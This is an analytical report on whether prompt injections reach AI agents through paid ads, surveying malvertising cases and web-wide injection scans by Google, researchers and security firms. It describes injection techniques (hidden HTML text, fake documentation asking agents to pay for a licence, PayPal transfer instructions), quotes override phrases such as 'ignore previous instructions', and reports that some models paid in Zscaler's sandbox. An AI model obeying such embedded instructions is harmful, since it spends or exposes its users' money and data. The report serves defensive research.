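Chatbots can also show ads. Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023 and added ads soon afterwards. That September, Malwarebytes' *Malicious ad served inside Bing’s AI chatbot* (2023) reported a case in which a user asked where to download Advanced IP Scanner, a tool for network administrators. When the user hovered over a link in the answer, an ad appeared ahead of the ordinary result, according to SiliconANGLE's *Scammers target Microsoft’s AI chatbot Bing Chat with malicious ads* (2023). The ad led to a copy of the software's site that offered malware. The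 attacker had broken into an Australian business's ad account and used it to run this ad and another aimed at lawyers, according to The CyberWire's *Malicious ads in a chatbot* (2023).

The Bing attack used an ordinary search ad in a new place. It relied on a person moving the pointer and clicking, so it didn't depend on whether the model had read the ad.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and then announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*). The ads appear below the answer for users on the Free and Go plans, and the more expensive plans have none. According to OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, an advertiser supplies a name, logo, headline, description, image and landing page. Advertisers can also describe the conversations in which their ad would be relevant, and OpenAI's system matches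 ads to the current conversation. An attacker could therefore reach people who are asking about a particular product, much as they could with a search keyword.

According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* for users, these ads run on separate systems and ChatGPT can't see them by default, so their text normally doesn't reach the model that writes the answer. An outside audit by Lurie and colleagues (2026), cited in *Ads for Agents*, found that ChatGPT shows ads below its answers and separate from them. The audit confirms the layout, but auditors who see only the screen can't verify what enters the model's input.

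The one documented exception is the "Ask ChatGPT" option in an ad's menu. When a user chooses it, the ad is passed to the model so that it can answer questions about it. If the user has allowed ChatGPT to refer to past chats, it can also draw on that conversation later. Few users are likely to do this with any one ad, and an attacker would have only a headline, a description and a picture to work with, and would have to get the text past OpenAI's review.

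ChatGPT keeps ads out of the model's input, but other assistants could work differently. *Ads for Agents* summarises a design proposed by Wu and Bao (2025) in which the assistant fetches ads through a tool and marks them as ads in the model's input. The marking helps the assistant tell the user which items are paid. But the model would read every ad it fetched, without the user clicking or deciding anything, so protection would depend on the model's resistance to prompt injection.

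## Searches of the live web for injections that arrived through ads

No known public report documents a prompt injection that reached an AI agent through a paid ad. In November 2026, *Ads for Agents* still cited only AdInject, a laboratory attack, as evidence that attackers can use ads this way. Researchers have found thousands of injections elsewhere on the web, so many people are already writing text aimed at AI. The lack of known cases from ads is strong evidence that they are rare only if someone would probably have noticed one.

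### What ad-security companies have reported

Publishers pay Confiant to scan ads as they load, so it is better placed than most to see an ad that carries a prompt injection. Its *Malvertising & Ad Quality Index* (2026) draws on more than a trillion ad impressions from 2025, of which one in 133 was dangerous or highly disruptive. Confiant lists the year's six biggest threats as malware disguised as useful tools, phishing, tech-support scams, forced redirects, investment scams and unlicensed gambling.

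All six target people. AI appears in the list as bait, as in ads that offered early access to OpenAI's video generator Sora but delivered malware, and as a cheap way to make fake celebrity endorsements. The *2026 digital advertising intelligence report* (2026) from The Media Trust, another company that scans ads, has a similar list of key threats. It covers criminals who use AI to write malware and to hide malicious ads from scanners, but not ads that attack AI agents.

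These lists are weaker evidence than the trillion impressions make them seem. If an attacker bought a million impressions on sites that Confiant protects, Confiant's scanner would load the ad about a million times. But a scanner built to find malware would probably not flag a static ad with a sentence meant for an AI model, unless Confiant had added a check for such text. Whether either company has such a check isn't public.

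### Scans for injected text

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that stores copies of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. Google first looked for familiar phrases, such as "if you are an AI". It then used its Gemini model to separate real attempts from passages in articles about prompt injection, which made up most of the matches, and people checked the results.

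Google found pranks, requests to add context to AI summaries, attempts to get AI assistants to recommend a business, and text meant to keep AI agents away. One page meant to keep agents away tried to lure them to another page that never finished loading. A few injections aimed to steal data, and several aimed to delete the user's files. Most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google saw little use of the more advanced attacks that security researchers had already published.

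The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals, so the increase could be a few pages or thousands. Google doesn't mention ads. The archive includes blogs, forums and their comments, but Google doesn't count injections from site owners and commenters separately.

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted injections on web pages in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion addresses, for 3,963 phrases, and reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Adding results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet servers, brought the total to 15,387.

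The sites themselves placed 78.4% of these injections. Another 20.1% were in material that sites host for others, such as job postings and marketplace listings, and 1.4% were in user comments. Khodayari and colleagues did not count ads separately. They would probably have classed a paid article or listing as hosted material, so the 20.1% could include a few injections from paid placements.

Most of the injections also couldn't have been placed with an ordinary ad. More than half were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page, and an advertiser can't write to the headers of a newspaper's site. About 87% of all the injections were invisible to people. The buyer of a static text ad can't hide text this way, so they would need different wording as well as a different place to put it.

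Forcepoint, a security company, published its findings on 22 April 2026, the same week as Google. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten cases that the company found by searching for four phrases, two versions of "ignore previous instructions" and two beginning "if you are". Four were in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's code that browsers don't display. Four more were in text that the page's styling hid, and one was in metadata. The tenth, a command to delete files, was visible in a content card, a boxed item on the page. A native ad can look the same, but Sewani describes the card as page content and doesn't describe any of the ten as an ad.

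Some of the people behind the ten injections were clearly attackers, such as the one who gave step-by-step instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. Sewani calls them all attackers, but others seem to be site owners who dislike AI scrapers or are having fun with them. One text told the AI to write a poem about corn instead of answering questions about the page. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint suspects that organised tools were used because several sites had the same text.

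Unit 42 had published a broader survey in March 2026, based on data from its security systems. Besides the page with hidden text for an AI ad reviewer, it describes a dozen cases and identifies 22 techniques for hiding an injection or making a model obey it. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make the AI produce irrelevant output, followed by destroying data at 14.2%. Unit 42 doesn't report how many pages it found, so these percentages don't measure how common injections are.

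In Unit 42's cases, the injected text was on the sites' own pages, for example in a footer, in hidden elements or in metadata. In one case, a script that the page loaded contained instructions for an AI to sign its user up for a paid plan. None of the 16 addresses that Unit 42 published as containing injections seems to belong to an ad network.

The reports also overlap. The page with the $5,000 PayPal instruction appears in both Forcepoint's and Unit 42's reports, and a fake running blog that tries to make agents buy shoes appears in both Unit 42's and Zscaler's. The four companies' reports are therefore somewhat weaker evidence than four independent reports would be.

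### Fake sites that agents find through search

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* comes closest to injection through ads, because the attackers had to bring agents to their own pages. In July 2026, the security company described two campaigns in which attackers filled their sites with keywords to rank high in ordinary search results. Zscaler does not mention paid ads.

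One site contained fake documentation for a software package that the attackers had invented. They used hidden text and metadata to tell the agent that it could fix an error by buying a developer licence for $3.00, with a link to a real payment service. A programmer's agent might well need a licence key, so the request fits the task. Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar site, including the fake running blog.

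Zscaler then built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit and ran it in a sandbox with no real money. Four of the 26 models it tested (15%) paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. All four date from 2025 or earlier. The 15% is a share of models and doesn't measure the chance that a given agent would pay. Zscaler doesn't report how many times it ran each model, and few people would let an agent spend without a limit.

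The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text instructing AI models to rank it as the official source. When Zscaler also gave the models the real site, none of the 26 accepted the fake. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given other sources but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given no other sources. An agent that looks up a company's known address before trusting a result would probably avoid this kind of deception.

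Paganini (2026) points out in *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money* that the fake sites could also trap people. One cryptocurrency wallet in the licence scam had received payments, but they were larger than the scam asked for, so Zscaler suspects the attacker had used the wallet before. No one has tied a payment to a deceived agent.

A sponsored search result could lead an agent to the same pages, just as sponsored results already lead people to fake download sites. If one did, a researcher who found the page would see an injection on the attacker's own site and might never learn that an ad had brought the agent there.

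### What each search could have caught

Common Crawl saves the HTML that a server sends but doesn't run the page's scripts, so most ad slots in its archive are empty. Google's search and the main part of Khodayari and colleagues' search could therefore have found injections in paid articles or archived landing pages, but hardly ever in banners or script-loaded native ads.

In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues used a live browser to revisit pages with injections in their visible structure and check whether a person would see the text. They looked only for text they had already found, so they would have missed an injection in a new ad. The text had disappeared in about a third of cases, and they couldn't always tell whether the site had changed or was showing automated browsers something different. A researcher who found an injection in an ad would have the same trouble confirming it,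 because the next visit would probably load another ad.

A live scan of ads would also need to be large. If an injected ad makes up a share p of the ads on the scanned sites, the scanner has to load about 3/p ads for a 95% chance of loading it at least once. For a share of one in a million, that is three million ads, more than four times the number of distinct ads that Zarras and colleagues collected in three months. Ads also depend on the visitor's location, interests and time of visit, so even three million might not be enough if the attacker targeted an audience that excluded the scanner.

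Scanners don't get the same ads as people, partly because ad systems filter out much of the traffic from data centres. According to *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), which compares automated crawlers with human browsing, websites also detect bots, and clicking on a cookie banner changes which scripts a page loads. Agents often accept these banners for their users, so they may load ads that a research crawler would miss if it didn't accept them.

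Telemetry from real browsing avoids some of these problems because the browsers load real ads. Unit 42 found an injection in a script, so its method isn't limited to stored HTML. But a security company usually sees only its customers' traffic, and neither Unit 42 nor Forcepoint says whether it collected the contents of ad frames.

All the text searches depend on known phrases or patterns. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections try to replace the model's task outright, but their phrases were largely designed to find such injections. The AdInject ad that got clicks contained no such command and would have matched none of Forcepoint's four phrases. These searches would also miss words in an image, as Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge.

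| Search | Material | Where the text sat | Could it have caught an injection in an ad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Stored pages | Site owners' pages in the published examples | In a paid article, but hardly ever in a display ad |
| Khodayari and colleagues | Stored pages and server scans | The site's own content (78.4%), hosted content (20.1%), user comments (1.4%) | In a paid article or listing, probably counted as hosted content |
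| Forcepoint | Telemetry, four phrases | Page code or page text | Only if its data included ads and the ad used one of the phrases |
| Unit 42 | Telemetry | Sites' own pages, once in a script | Possibly, if its data included ad frames |
| Zscaler | Malicious sites | Attackers' own pages | Only on a landing page, perhaps without the link to the ad |
| Confiant | Over a trillion ad impressions | No injection reported | Yes, if it checks ads for text aimed at AI |

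*Ads for Agents* collected 6,499 ads from the tools that agents call, in the form in which a model would receive them. The researchers didn't let any model act on the text, in case it contained instructions. They checked the ads for labels and links but not for injections, so the study can't show whether any of the ads contained them.

### Rare or poorly watched

Attackers have cheaper options than ads. They can put an injection of any length on their own page for almost nothing, hide it from people and draw agents in through ordinary search results, as the attackers Zscaler described did. No ad network reviews the text or charges for each impression.

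User comments are an even better comparison, because they also put a stranger's words on someone else's site, usually for free. Only 220 of the 12,075 injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl were in comments. If so few people post injections in comments, it would be surprising if many paid to place them in ads. The comparison is incomplete because Common Crawl leaves out most social media, where comments are most common and where Google says others have seen injections.

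People are also an easier target than AI agents for criminals who buy ads. Help Net Security's *That attractive online ad might be a malware trap* reports that malvertising incidents rose by 42% in 2025. *AI Coding Tools Under Fire* (Cohen, 2026) counts at least 20 malware campaigns that targeted AI tools and their users between February 2025 and March 2026. Many of these attackers know how to buy ads, but they mostly used AI products to attract human victims. That makes sense while agents are a tiny share of the audience and the best models ignore most deceptive ads.

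The evidence for poor monitoring is at least as direct. The teams that search for injections mostly have data without ads, and the companies that see the ads report on threats to people, not to AI agents. Confiant says nobody in the ad industry sees an ad's whole path from buyer to reader, so a publisher who receives a complaint about an agent's odd behaviour may be unable to find out which ad was on the page. It also found that the worst of 13 large ad-selling platforms let through security violations at 300 times the rate of the best, so an attacker could choose a platform that does little checking.

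The lack of reports should therefore change anyone's estimate only slightly. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an ad-borne injection has reached agents in the past two years, and a 10% chance that current monitoring would have led to a public report if one had. The lack of a report should lower their estimate to about 47%. If the chance of a report were 90%, their estimate should fall to about 9%. These figures are invented, but the real chance of a report seems closer to 10% than 90%.

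Both explanations can be right, and the attack is probably rare at present. Attackers' incentives are better evidence of this than the lack of known cases, because attackers have cheaper ways to reach agents and better uses for an ad budget. The attack could become more common if companies confine their agents to well-known sites. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of injection on the 10,000 most popular domains than on less popular ones, and the agents could not visit an attacker's own page. The attacker would then have to get text onto a permitted site, and buying an ad is one of the few ways an outsider can do that.
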